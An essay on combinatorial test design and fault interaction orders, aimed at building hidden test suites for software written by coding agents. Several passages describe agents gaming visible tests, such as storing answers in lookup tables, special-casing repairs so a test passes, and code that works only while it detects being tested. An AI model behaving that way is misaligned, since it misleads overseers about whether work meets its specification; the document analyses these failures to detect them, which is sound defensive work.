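The query with HAVING and no grouping doesn't belong among the ordinary tests, but if the specification requires an error message for it, a hidden test should check that the engine produces one. *Repairing Over-Constrained Models for Combinatorial Robustness Testing* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) separates two kinds of constraint. An exclusion-constraint removes combinations that a tester can't run or has no interest in, such as a NOT inside the HAVING condition of a query that has no HAVING clause. An error-constraint marks combinations that a user could enter and the program should refuse.

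Each invalid value or combination normally gets its own test, in which everything else is valid, because a program usually stops at the first error and never examines the rest of the input. Testers call this input masking. The following query has two errors.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM employees
WHERE height > 180
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query has two errors: it names a column, `height`, that doesn't exist, and it uses HAVING without grouping. An engine that doesn't check HAVING will still report an error because of `height`, so it passes the test and the missing check goes undetected. Invalid values also mask valid ones. If a row of the main array contained an unknown column, the engine would stop at that error, and the row's 36 pairs would count as covered without having been tested.

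Fögen and Lichter generate these tests by negating each error-constraint in turn, keeping all the others, and generating rows that satisfy the result. Every row then breaks exactly one rule. AETG, ACTS and Microsoft's PICT support invalid single values in a similar way, but they need a workaround for a forbidden combination such as HAVING without grouping.

One test per error isn't always enough. An engine might detect HAVING without grouping in a simple query but miss it inside a subquery. Fögen and Lichter cite an industrial case in which error handling depended on the valid values around the error, so the testers had to repeat each error with different valid values. They also cite a finding that error-handling code can contain up to three times as many faults as normal code.

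An engine that rejects every query will pass a test that expects an error. A simple safeguard is to pair the test with a nearly identical valid query. If the engine rejects HAVING without grouping but accepts the same query with a GROUP BY added, it probably rejected the first query for the right reason.

### Claude's C Compiler

An agent-written compiler shows what happens when a test suite leaves out invalid inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, about 186,000 lines of Rust, while working against the GCC torture suite, which has more than 900 C programs. The finished compiler passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on the SpecBench compiler tests, which were not used in its development. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones.

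It passed more than 97% of the composed tests on valid programs, so combining features was not the main problem. But it did badly on the 61 held-out tests that contain invalid programs. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a second definition of the same variable, a `break` statement outside any loop, and a line that stores the text "hello" in a numeric variable.

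A score of 83.3% means about 50 failures. If the compiler passed 97% of the 238 valid programs, at most seven of those failures came from valid programs and at least 43 came from the 61 invalid ones.

Zhao and colleagues call this a "missing dimension" of the test suite. In this section's terms, the torture suite had no factor for validity. A covering array built from the same features would have had the same gap at every strength, because raising the strength covers more combinations of the existing values but adds no new values. If every value in the model is valid, even a suite with every possible combination of loops, pointers and structures contains only valid programs.

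Reading the C standard sentence by sentence would have exposed the omission, because the standard contains many rules about programs that a compiler must diagnose. Each rule becomes an error-constraint with at least one test of its own. Even careful work can leave out error tests. COINSE's *Higher Strength Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2013), which publishes models of `grep`, `sed`, `make` and two other Unix programs, leaves the parameters marked "error" out of its arrays. This is reasonable for a study of interactions, but anyone reusing the arrays as a hidden suite would have to add the error tests.

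### Order and state

Each test in the SQL model runs one query on prepared data. Databases also process sequences of statements that change the data, and some faults depend on the order of those statements. An ordinary covering array can specify that a test includes both an insertion and a deletion, but not which comes first.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced sequence covering arrays in 2012 to deal with this. Each row is an ordering of the same events. At strength t, every possible order of any t events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between. Two rows are always enough at strength two, because an ordering and its reverse together contain every pair of events in both orders.

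Strength three takes more test sequences. Suppose a tester wants to insert a record, update it, delete it and build an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches). These four events have 24 possible orderings, but six well-chosen ones are enough to include every order of any three events.

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete | insert | update | index |
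| 2 | insert | delete | index | update |
| 3 | update | insert | index | delete |
| 4 | update | delete | index | insert |
| 5 | index | insert | update | delete |
| 6 | index | delete | update | insert |

Suppose an engine adds new rows to an existing index but doesn't remove them when they're deleted. A search through the index might then return a row that no longer exists. The fault requires creating the index, then inserting a row, then deleting it, and only test 5 uses that order. Each test ends with a query that checks the table's final contents. The table should start with some rows in it, so that deletions and updates that come before the insertion have something to act on.

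Researchers have used these arrays to test more than ordinary software. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used them to reorder the answer options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A relatively small number of orderings revealed many cases where the model wasn't robust to the reordering.

Another approach is to treat the program's state as one more input. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (Asif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with TECTON, a tool that tests web services. Earlier tools reached a given state through a chain of calls, and one failed call could ruin the whole test. TECTON instead puts suitable records into a mock database and then makes a single call. The NULL factor in the SQL model works the same way.

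Preparing the state is simpler and makes failures easier to interpret, but it can't replace sequences entirely because it skips the steps by which the program would normally reach that state. If the tester loaded a correct index, the faulty one would go unnoticed. If an agent wrote the engine from scratch, the tester may not know the storage format and would then have to build the state through the engine's own statements.

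### How modellers go wrong

People who work on the method agree that it depends heavily on the model. Borazjany and colleagues write that effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on the model's quality, and IWCT calls modelling crucial but "a difficult problem". Park notes that the choice of classes may depend on the tester's experience and intuition, and cites a 1991 analysis by Weyuker and Jeng, which showed that testing by classes can do better than, as well as, or worse than random testing, depending on how the tester draws the classes. These sources give good reason to expect two testers to produce different models from the same specification, but they don't measure how much the models differ, and such measurements are scarce.

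Fögen and Lichter document how a badly written constraint can require a test that cannot exist. Their example is a registration form that should reject a customer whose title doesn't match the given name, and should also reject the text "123" in any field. The model's only real given names are John and Jane. A tester could write the rule for women as "Mrs can't go with John" or as "Mrs must go with Jane". Both allow the same valid inputs, but the second also marks "Mrs, 123" as an invalid combination that needs its own test. That test is impossible because "123" already breaks the rule for given names.

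Fögen and Lichter call a model over-constrained when its constraints keep some of the invalid inputs it describes out of the test suite. The faults those inputs would reveal can then stay hidden. They say that real models often have this problem, and they propose an automatic check that lists the missing combinations and the constraints that may be responsible.

### Drafting the model with a language model

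Language models can now do part of this work. In *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models* (2025), Furman, Farchi and colleagues at IBM describe their first experience using them this way. In common testing scenarios, the language models easily supplied the factors and values, and a second round of prompts about use cases helped find interactions and constraints. This seems plausible, since factors and values often appear by name in the specification, while a constraint may follow only from reading several passages together.

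Asif and colleagues give the language model a narrower task. They found that models cover whole nested structures poorly, so TECTON first breaks each structure into simple parts such as numbers and strings. The language model divides each part's possible values into classes and suggests specific values, such as −10, 32, 60, 80 and 115 for a temperature in Fahrenheit. Ordinary code then adds constraints and combines the values. On standard benchmarks, TECTON's tests ran 70% of the lines of code on average, 20 percentage points more than earlier tools that relied on sequences of calls, and exposed twice as many runtime errors. The language model cost less than $0.10 per application.

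TECTON's automatic constraints cover only structure, for example that a list of two items has no third item, so they can allow values that contradict each other. One of the paper's own examples combines three low temperatures with three high ones, and the resulting tests include a forecast with a low of 42 and a high of 32. That forecast could be useful for testing error handling, but a hidden test that expected a normal answer to it would be unfair.

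Completeness is harder to judge. In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), human evaluators gave test cases written by people an average of 4.04 for completeness, compared with 3.91 for GPT-4o and 3.61 for LLaMA 3.1. GPT-4o also scored lower than people on relevance (3.98 against 4.30) because it often included unnecessary details. Both language models are now old, and the study rated test cases rather than input models, so these figures are only a rough guide to what current systems would leave out.

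To catch gaming, the input model should come from the specification, not from the agent's program. Park describes tools that extract constraints from source code, which work well for finding out which configurations will compile. But a tool of that kind applied to Claude's C Compiler would find no rule against `break` outside a loop, because the compiler has none. The same language model also should not write both the program and the input model without independent review. If it overlooks a requirement when it writes the code, it may well overlook the same requirement when it lists the factors, and the hidden tests would then fail to check for it.

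## How many conditions it takes to trigger an ordinary software failure

After building the model, the tester chooses the array's strength. If the strength is too low, the array may leave out the combinations on which the program fails, but each step up multiplies the number of tests. The right strength depends on the interaction order of the program's faults. A fault's order is the smallest number of factor values that must occur together to trigger the failure. Nobody knows these orders in a new program beforehand, so researchers have estimated them from bug reports on older programs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared several kinds of software this way and called the order the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number.

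### Reading an order from a bug report

*Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) quotes two simple examples from medical device recalls. One device let its user set the carbon dioxide alarm above the upper limit without an alarm sounding. A single value causes that failure, so its order is one. The other device, a ventilator, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. That failure depends on two conditions, so its order is two, and NIST's standard example of a two-way fault comes from it.

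The most complex recall in the same records involved a failure that required four conditions. *Combinatorial Software Testing* lists them: the device had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A strength-two array could easily lack a test that combines all four.

To confirm that the ventilator fault has order two, an engineer would have to see the machine work at 0 meters with a higher flow, and at a low flow with a different altitude setting. Few bug reports are likely to include both checks, so whoever classifies the report has to use judgement. For example, in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) counted one condition, opening the window, for a Mozilla web browser report that reads "Subscribe window is blank until you enter a search term". But the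 failure disappears once the user types something, so the empty search box could count as a second condition.

The order can also depend on how someone describes the failure. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft kept resetting itself. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo attribute this to a complex series of events, while Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe two conditions: the craft was collecting a particular type of data, and the load from medium-priority tasks exceeded a certain level. The second description gives an order of two, but it would help only a tester whose model had a factor for task load.

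### The counts

*Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) compiles figures for five kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures at each order or below, with the sample sizes from the original studies.

| Software | Reports | Order 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
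| Apache web server | 171 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | not given | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Over 15 years, there were 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 records contained enough information to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs would have detected all but three of those 109 failures (97%).

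For Mozilla, Kuhn and Reilly reviewed every entry marked as verified, fixed and critical. For Apache, they used an older bug database because the new one held too few reports. The NASA reports come from the development and integration testing of a large system that collects and stores scientific data. The network security figures come from a 2006 dissertation by K. Z. Bell. These figures may be a different kind of evidence, since Fögen and Lichter's *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* describes Bell's work with Vouk as simulations that draw on a public database of security flaws.

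The five rows differ most at orders one and two, and are much closer together from order three upwards. Single values account for 17% of failures in one row and 68% in another, and including pairs raises the total to between 62% and 97%.

The figures for order six rest on very few reports. About one Mozilla report (0.6%) and six Apache reports (3.6%) described failures of order six. Apache had no failures of order five. Kuhn and Reilly warn that Apache reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, so some of those six failures may have had a lower order.

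Smaller studies fit the same broad pattern, with one exception. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a test of operating-system functions from 15 commercial systems, where single values triggered more than 80% of the detected errors. They also cite a test of the Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing pairs of input values detected over 80% of the flaws in its planning component but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces, and nobody checked how many conditions it took to trigger the rest.

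### The interaction rule

NIST calls its generalization from these results the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer involve three or more. If no failure in a program involves more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports a maximum of six factors "in thousands of failure reports".

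Later data sets cover the MySQL database, another set of Apache reports and the NeoKylin operating system, among others. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker plot them beside the older ones in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, and none includes a failure that took more than six conditions to trigger. NIST's evidence also includes an aircraft collision-avoidance module, but NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes that researchers planted the errors in that module.

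Kuhn, Simos and Kacker offer a partial explanation for why most failures involve only a few variables. They counted the variables in 7,685 `if` and `while` conditions from avionics software and found a distribution similar to that of the failures. Most conditions test only one or two variables, so the similarity makes sense if faults often sit in code that runs only when some condition is true. But a fault inside three nested `if` statements can depend on three variables even though each statement tests only one. The counts for single conditions therefore can't set an upper limit on the number of variables involved in a failure.

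### What bug reports leave out

The published percentages cover only failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained well enough to classify. Of the 342 medical device recalls, 233 were not explained well enough. If all of those had needed more than two conditions, pairwise testing would have detected only 106 of the 342 failures, or 31%. If none had, it would have detected 99%. The true figure is probably much closer to 99%, but the unclassified recalls may well be harder cases than the 109 classified ones.

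*The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) compared simple, reproducible bugs with bugs that depend on at least one indirect factor and are generally hard to reproduce. The hard-to-reproduce bugs had higher interaction orders on average. Failures that engineers struggle to reproduce are more likely to have incomplete reports, so discarding incomplete reports may remove high-order failures more often than low-order ones.

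High-order failures are also less likely to happen. In the SQL model, which has eight factors of three values each, if all queries are equally common, a fault of order two affects one query in nine and a fault of order seven affects one in 2,187. Users will run into the order-two fault far sooner. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that the reports don't show how thoroughly anyone had tested the software, so people may have been finding the easier bugs.

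In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of defect research in general, arguing that data sets full of easily detected bugs lead researchers to design tools around faults that testing already catches. Their own study compares more than 14,000 defects from C, C++ and Java projects, half of which surfaced only after release. The post-release defects were concentrated in older, frequently modified code. The study measures properties of the code and its history rather than the number of interacting conditions needed to trigger each failure, so it can't confirm or refute the limit of six.

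The Apache reports with long lists of settings may overstate how many conditions were needed to trigger the failure. A Mozilla report might understate the number by attributing a failure to one function call that sets several conditions internally. Kuhn and Reilly also found bugs described only by a particular web page that triggered them, with no indication of which features of the page mattered.

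A bug report may also leave out settings that the user never touched. Suppose the SQL engine returns wrong totals for a query with an inner join and grouping, but only if the query has no filter and no row limit. The user reports a problem with joins and grouping, so the failure appears to have order two. Its order is actually four, because adding a filter or a limit makes it disappear. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) gives a similar example of a fault that appears to involve two features but has order four.

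Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say t-way testing can be treated as effectively exhaustive when each variable has a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Most real variables meet the first condition only after testers group their values into classes, so the researchers prefer the word "pseudoexhaustive".

Most of these studies also concern valid inputs. Fögen and Lichter examined 683 bug reports from a new life-insurance system with 2.5 million lines of code. Of the 434 reports that described failures, 51 involved invalid input, including some that needed a mix of valid and invalid values. Orders measured on valid inputs may not apply to error handling, which is another reason to test the two separately.

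### Experiments with higher strengths

Bug reports include only the failures people happened to find. A stronger check is to run every combination and count how many of the failures a covering array would have caught. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe such a check on NIST's tests for the Document Object Model, a standard way for programs to work with the contents of a web page. The original suite used 36,626 tests to cover every combination of the chosen values. A strength-four suite found all the same failures with 1,818 tests, about 5% as many.

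The lower strengths found far fewer failures. At strength two, 702 tests found 27 failures. At strength three, 1,342 tests found the same number, but at strength four the tests found 72. A tester who stopped at strength three because it found no more failures than strength two would have missed 45. This is a serious flaw in the common advice to raise the strength until the results level off, since the number of failures found can level off and then jump.

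In a second example from the same presentation, the task was to find configurations that made a network simulator deadlock. The simulator had 14 parameters and about 31 million configurations. Covering all pairs of values took 28 tests, and none of them deadlocked, so no single value or pair of values was enough to cause a deadlock. The 161 tests at strength three found two or three deadlocks, depending on how long the simulation ran, and the 752 tests at strength four found 14.

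Even tests of strength four can miss many faults. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) used train-control software with deliberately inserted faults. Tests of strength two detected 52% of the faults on average, strength three 57% and strength four 60%. The study suggests that faults may involve more factors than people had thought, though it calls its results inconclusive.

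I think a different explanation fits these numbers better.

Raising the strength by two steps gained only eight points, even though it would have had a fair chance of exposing faults of order five or six. The strength-four tests also never ran 12% of the code, so they couldn't expose any faults there. According to the study, the software depends on timing and on continuous values. Many of the missed faults may therefore have needed a value or a delay that wasn't in the model, and raising the strength doesn't add those.

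*Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019) studied configuration failures in one application. Its strength-five suite produced 2,455 failing configurations, and 382 of them (about 16%) remained after the researchers removed those that repeated failures from the lower strengths. They conclude that pairs were not enough to trigger most of the failures. However, these are counts of configurations, not faults, and one fault can make hundreds of configurations fail.

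### The dispute over pairwise testing

Pairwise (strength-two) testing has been the most used in industry and the most criticised. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, reject its status as a "best practice". Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things, so the objection is to the hype rather than the technique.

Their paper changed at least one tester's mind. DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007) is by a tester who had recommended the method in 2004 but later withdrew much of that support. On one failing project, the tester spent a long time preparing a pairwise table before touching the product. A manager liked the table because it would impress the auditors, but the product was too unstable for such tests to be useful. A reader's reply adds that testers often enter a combination of values but don't continue far enough to see how the program uses them. A test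 like that counts towards coverage but can't reveal a wrong result.

Some evidence also favours strength two. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports ten projects at six companies in which two small teams tested the same application at the same time, one choosing its tests by hand and the other using a pairwise tool. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. They found everything the manual teams found, and in five projects they found more. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, later founded a company that sells such a tool. The study had no teams working at strength three. It shows that pairwise testing can find more defects than ordinary manual selection, but not that it finds nearly all of them.

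A more basic criticism is that researchers knew little about what interaction faults look like in code. Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, wrote that nobody knew how common real ones were or whether current techniques could find them effectively. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, made a similar complaint about feature interactions in real systems. A bug report that mentions two settings doesn't prove that two pieces of code interact.

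In *How do bugs surface?*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2016) analyzed 666 bug reports from two applications, looking for failure triggers in the workload and the surrounding environment as well as in the application itself. NIST cites the study in support of the interaction rule, but a model of input values tends to leave out workload and environment.

### Choosing a strength

The number of tests each step requires depends on the model. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker give test counts for nine Android settings with 172,800 possible configurations. The table lists these counts beside the lowest and highest percentages from the five kinds of software above.

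| Strength | Tests for the Android settings | Failures at or below that order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 62–97% |
| 3 | 137 | 87–99% |
| 4 | 625 | 96–100% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 96–100% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 100% |

Going from two conditions to three adds 108 tests and raises the worst case from 62% to 87%. Going from three to four adds 488 tests and raises it to 96%. Going from four to five adds another 1,907 tests, and none of the five cases gains more than about two percentage points.

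These percentages assume that the model contains the right values and that the tester knows the correct result of each test. However, an array also catches, by chance, some faults that take more conditions to trigger than its strength. For example, the four-row array for processors, operating systems and protocols has strength two but contains half of the triples.

For human-written software whose factors have few values, strength two is a reasonable first pass, but passing every test at that strength is weak evidence that the software works. Strength three is a better default. Strength four is worth the extra tests when a program can work out the expected results automatically, or when a missed failure would be expensive. Kuhn and Reilly recommend between three and six, based on how dependable the software has to be, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recommend four to six. In the SQL model, any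 three factors have 27 combinations of values and any four have 81, so strength three needs at least 27 tests and strength four at least 81. Both minimums are far below the 6,561 possible queries.

This data offers little support for testing interactions of more than four factors, but six is not a natural limit on how many conditions a fault can require. A programmer can write a seven-factor fault in one line, by making the SQL engine sort incorrectly only when seven of the eight factors have particular values.

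We can roughly bound how common failures of order above six are. If they made up a fraction p of all reported failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent reports would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The four studies with known sample sizes contain 803 reports in total, so even if those were a random sample, as many as one reported failure in 270 could have an order above six. Thousands of reports would tighten the bound to about one in a thousand, but only for the kinds of failure that people notice and manage to explain.

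## Why code optimized against tests may fail differently

The usual advice on strength comes from bug reports on software that people wrote in the ordinary way. A coding agent that revises a program until the visible tests pass could leave a different mix of faults. That would affect the choice of strength but not the array's guarantee.

The guarantee depends only on the table of tests, so it holds regardless of who wrote the program or what caused the fault. But a tester who chooses t = 3 because about 90% of past failures needed at most three conditions is assuming that the new program will fail in roughly the same way as the old ones.

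Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2014), in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, acknowledge that nobody knows this distribution for a new program. A tester can only estimate it from experience, for example as 60% of faults at order one, 25% at two, 10% at three and 5% at four. NIST's data are some evidence that the mix depends on how the faults arose. When researchers planted errors in 41 versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance module, finding them all required strength-five tests, and Kuhn and colleagues note that these errors were harder to detect than real-world ones.

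### Visible tests remove the easy faults

In Kuhn and colleagues' rounded figures for the web-server data, single values triggered about 40% of failures, pairs triggered another 30%, and three or fewer conditions triggered almost 90% in total. Suppose a new program starts with 100 faults in those proportions, and the agent properly fixes every fault that the visible tests expose.

| | Original program | Visible tests remove order one | Visible tests also remove order two |
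|---|---|---|---|
| Order one | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Order two | 30 | 30 (50%) | 0 |
| Order three | 20 | 20 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Higher orders | 10 | 10 (17%) | 10 (33%) |
| Share that strength two is sure to catch | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Share that strength three is sure to catch | 90% | 83% | 67% |

A pairwise suite that would have caught 70% of the original faults catches half of those that survive the visible tests. If the visible tests already cover every pair, a hidden pairwise suite catches only the surviving faults triggered by combinations of three or more values that happen to appear in its rows.

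The general formula is short. Let F(t) be the share of the original faults with order t or lower, and suppose the visible tests remove everything up to order s. A hidden suite of strength t, higher than s, is then sure to catch this share of what remains:

$$\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$$

The agent's work improves the program, reducing its faults from 100 to 60 or 30, and the pairwise suite misses the same 30 faults in every column. But a pass becomes less informative, because once the agent has fixed every fault the pairwise suite can detect, a hidden pairwise suite would probably pass whether or not the other 30 faults existed.

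There is some older evidence that faults are more common in code that tests rarely run. Kuhn and colleagues cite NASA research in which rarely executed code had over 100 times as many faults per line as frequently executed code.

SpecBench comes close to the table's middle column, because its visible tests exercise one feature each and most agents pass nearly all of them. But optimizing against visible tests removes only the faults those tests can expose. Claude's C Compiler passed its whole development suite and still accepted many invalid programs, so even order-one faults can survive if no test includes the value that triggers them.

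The calculation also assumes that the agent's repairs are genuine, but a poor repair can raise a fault's order. Suppose the SQL engine gives wrong totals whenever a query combines an inner join with grouping by one column, and the visible suite contains one such query, without a filter. If the agent special-cases the unfiltered combination, the visible test passes, but the engine still fails when the query has either kind of filter. Each remaining failure now requires three conditions instead of two. A hidden pairwise array might have only one row that combines the join with the grouping, and if that row has no filter, the array misses the fault. How often agents make repairs like this is an open question.

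### How the mix shifts during testing

In practice, testing seldom removes every fault of one order before it starts removing faults of the next. *A Model for T-Way Fault Profile Evolution during Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2017) addresses this gradual removal. As Kacker and Kuhn explain in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (2016), the model starts from two assumptions, one about how many variables the branch conditions in code involve and one about the proportion of t-way combinations that testing has covered so far.

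Under this model, fault orders in untested software are distributed much like the number of variables in branch conditions. Testing and use uncover low-order faults sooner, so high-order faults make up a growing share of those that remain. Kacker and Kuhn report that the model closely reproduces observed fault distributions. At each order, it includes as a special case the basic exponential reliability model, a standard formula in which the number of remaining faults declines exponentially as testing continues.

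A simplified calculation shows how this works. If every factor has three values, a random test contains a given t-way combination with probability $1/3^t$. A fault of order t therefore survives n random tests with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{3^t}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/3^t}$$

The table applies this to the same 100 faults, treating the ten of higher order as order four.

| Visible random tests | Order 1 left | Order 2 left | Order 3 left | Order 4 left | Share strength two catches | Share strength three catches |
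|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 31% | 73% |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0% | 14% |

After 100 varied tests, only about three faults remain, and a strength-three suite isn't guaranteed to expose most of them. The number remaining depends on how many different tests the agent has, because running the same 30 tests for another week exposes nothing new. Visible suites that exercise one feature at a time cover far fewer pairs than random tests would, so they leave more order-two faults for a hidden suite to find.

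In a 2004 comparison, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in projects still in development were harder to trigger than failures in products already in use, at every order with data. Intuition suggests the opposite, since testing should have removed the easy faults from the products. Some famous failures in deployed systems also had simple triggers. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and a zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

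This is a reason not to assume that tested software contains only exotic faults, but it's a weak test of the model because it compares different kinds of software. The products were medical devices and commercial operating systems, while the projects were a browser, a web server and a NASA database. Medical device software is fairly small, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 lines, and may have had easier faults from the start. A proper test would follow one program over time.

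Selection may also be stronger with a coding agent than with a human team. The agent often has one fixed suite and stops when that suite passes, while users of a released product keep trying inputs nobody planned for, so I trust the direction of the calculation more than its percentages.

### Stored answers and failure density

Some gamed programs are much easier to catch than their fault order suggests, because they have a high failure density, meaning they fail on a large share of all possible inputs. The eight-factor SQL model has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible queries. A lookup-table solution that stores the answers to 20 of them can fail on the other 6,541, or 99.7%. By comparison, a single two-way fault affects one query in nine (11%), and a single six-way fault affects one in 729 (0.14%).

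One random query is therefore almost certain to expose the lookup table. It takes six to have a better than even chance of hitting the two-way fault, and about 500 for the six-way fault.

The lookup table does have an interaction order, but the visible tests determine it. The model has 1,512 three-way interactions and each query contains 56 of them, so 20 stored queries contain at most 1,120 and miss at least 392. If every unstored answer is wrong, any query containing a missing interaction fails, so the order is at most three. It would be two if the stored queries left out some pair. In general, the order of a pure lookup table is the smallest t for which the visible tests don't cover every t-way interaction.

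Low order implies a fairly high density. Any order-two fault in this model affects at least 11% of queries. But a program can fail often and still have a high order. Take a program with eight on-off options that fails whenever an even number of them are on. It fails on half of all inputs, yet no seven settings guarantee a failure, because the eighth can always prevent it. Its order is therefore eight, even though a handful of arbitrary tests would expose it.

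Confusing the two measures can lead to badly wrong estimates. Kuhn and colleagues detected 14 deadlocks in 752 tests of the network simulator, which has about 31 million configurations. They divide 14 by the total number of configurations, rather than by the number tested, and get 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. But when they tested 752 random configurations for comparison, they found 10 to 13 deadlocks on average, which points to a density between 1% and 2%. That is tens of thousands of times higher than their figure, even though no pair of settings was enough to guarantee a deadlock.

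Failure density is also the closest thing to a relevant measurement for model-written code. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write 233,300 solutions to short Python tasks. They compared the solutions' outputs with those of reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty programs. About 16% of the faulty programs failed more than 99% of their tests, the median one failed about a third, and 30,513 failed at most a quarter.

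Most of these faults were easy to trigger, but the figures probably overstate the share of all inputs that trigger them, because a language model wrote extra tests to find differences from the reference solutions. Half of the prompts were also deliberately defective, for example ambiguous or incomplete. The models were mostly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they didn't revise their code against a visible test suite. A study of agents that did might find many fewer programs that fail almost every test.

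Hamidi and colleagues go further and conclude that language models make a different kind of mistake from people, because test suites built to detect small artificial changes to a program triggered only about a third of the model-written faults. But they had first narrowed the collection to the hardest fault for each task and model, and they didn't select human faults the same way. Hard human faults might escape such suites just as often.

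No published study appears to report the interaction orders of faults in model-written code, let alone in code that agents have optimized against tests. A researcher could measure them by taking failing programs from a benchmark like SpecBench and changing one condition at a time until each failure disappeared. Until someone does, applying the old percentages to agents' code is an extrapolation.

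### Isolated features fail in many pairs at once

Implementing features in isolation shifts failures back towards interactions among only a few features. In SpecBench's database case, joins and grouping each worked alone but shared no list of columns. A single design omission like this can make a whole family of combinations fail.

Suppose the SQL engine fails whenever a query has any join and any grouping. The model has two kinds of join and two kinds of grouping, so four pairs of values trigger the failure, and 44% of queries contain one of them. If combining a subquery with either feature also causes a failure, the engine fails whenever at least two of the three are present, which is 74% of queries. These failures all have order two, but they are far more common than a single two-way fault, which affects 11% of queries.

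In the extreme case, every feature works alone but no two work together. The engine then handles only the query with every factor at its default and the 16 queries that change one factor. It fails on the other 6,544, or 99.7%, about the same share as the lookup table with 20 answers. A table that stored those 17 answers would produce the same results on all 6,561 modelled queries. A tester could tell the two apart from outside only by varying something that the model holds fixed, such as the salary in a filter, because the engine would still answer correctly with a new salary and the table wouldn't.

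Bug-report statistics describe this situation poorly because they count reports rather than design flaws. One flaw could produce one report or dozens, depending on how many combinations users tried and whether a developer recognized the common cause. The percentage of order-two faults would therefore change even if the software stayed the same.

A strength-two array is enough for detection, and usually several of its rows will fail. Those failures can hide other faults. If the engine fails on every query with a join and grouping, a tester can't use those queries to find a separate fault that needs a join, grouping and descending order. To get a complete list of faults, the tester has to have the first one repaired and run the suite again, but one failure is enough to show that the program doesn't meet its specification.

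If the visible tests cover every pair of features, an agent might write separate code for each pair and leave triples broken, just as it wrote separate code for single features. This is a guess. The SpecBench experiments with composed visible tests don't settle it because they report the size of the gap, not which combinations still failed.

The guess fits the result for lookup tables, whose order is always one above the highest strength the visible suite fully covers. It would therefore be sensible to base the hidden suite's strength on the visible suite as well as on old bug reports. If the visible tests cover only single values, strength two is the minimum that targets new interactions, and strength three allows for some higher-order faults. If they already cover all pairs, strength three is the minimum and strength four is safer.

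### Failures that depend on a cue

A program can also work properly until a particular cue appears, or only while it detects that it is being tested. Whether a covering array can reveal this depends on the cue. A strength-t array contains every cue made of t or fewer modelled values and may contain longer ones by chance, but an array of any strength cannot produce a cue that lies outside the model.

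Researchers have measured this with hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Each Trojan has a trigger that detects a certain pattern and a payload that does the damage. Kitsos, Simos and colleagues observe in *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing* (2015) that established correctness tests work poorly against Trojans because the model of the system doesn't include them. A covering array can still activate a Trojan if the trigger reads inputs that the array varies.

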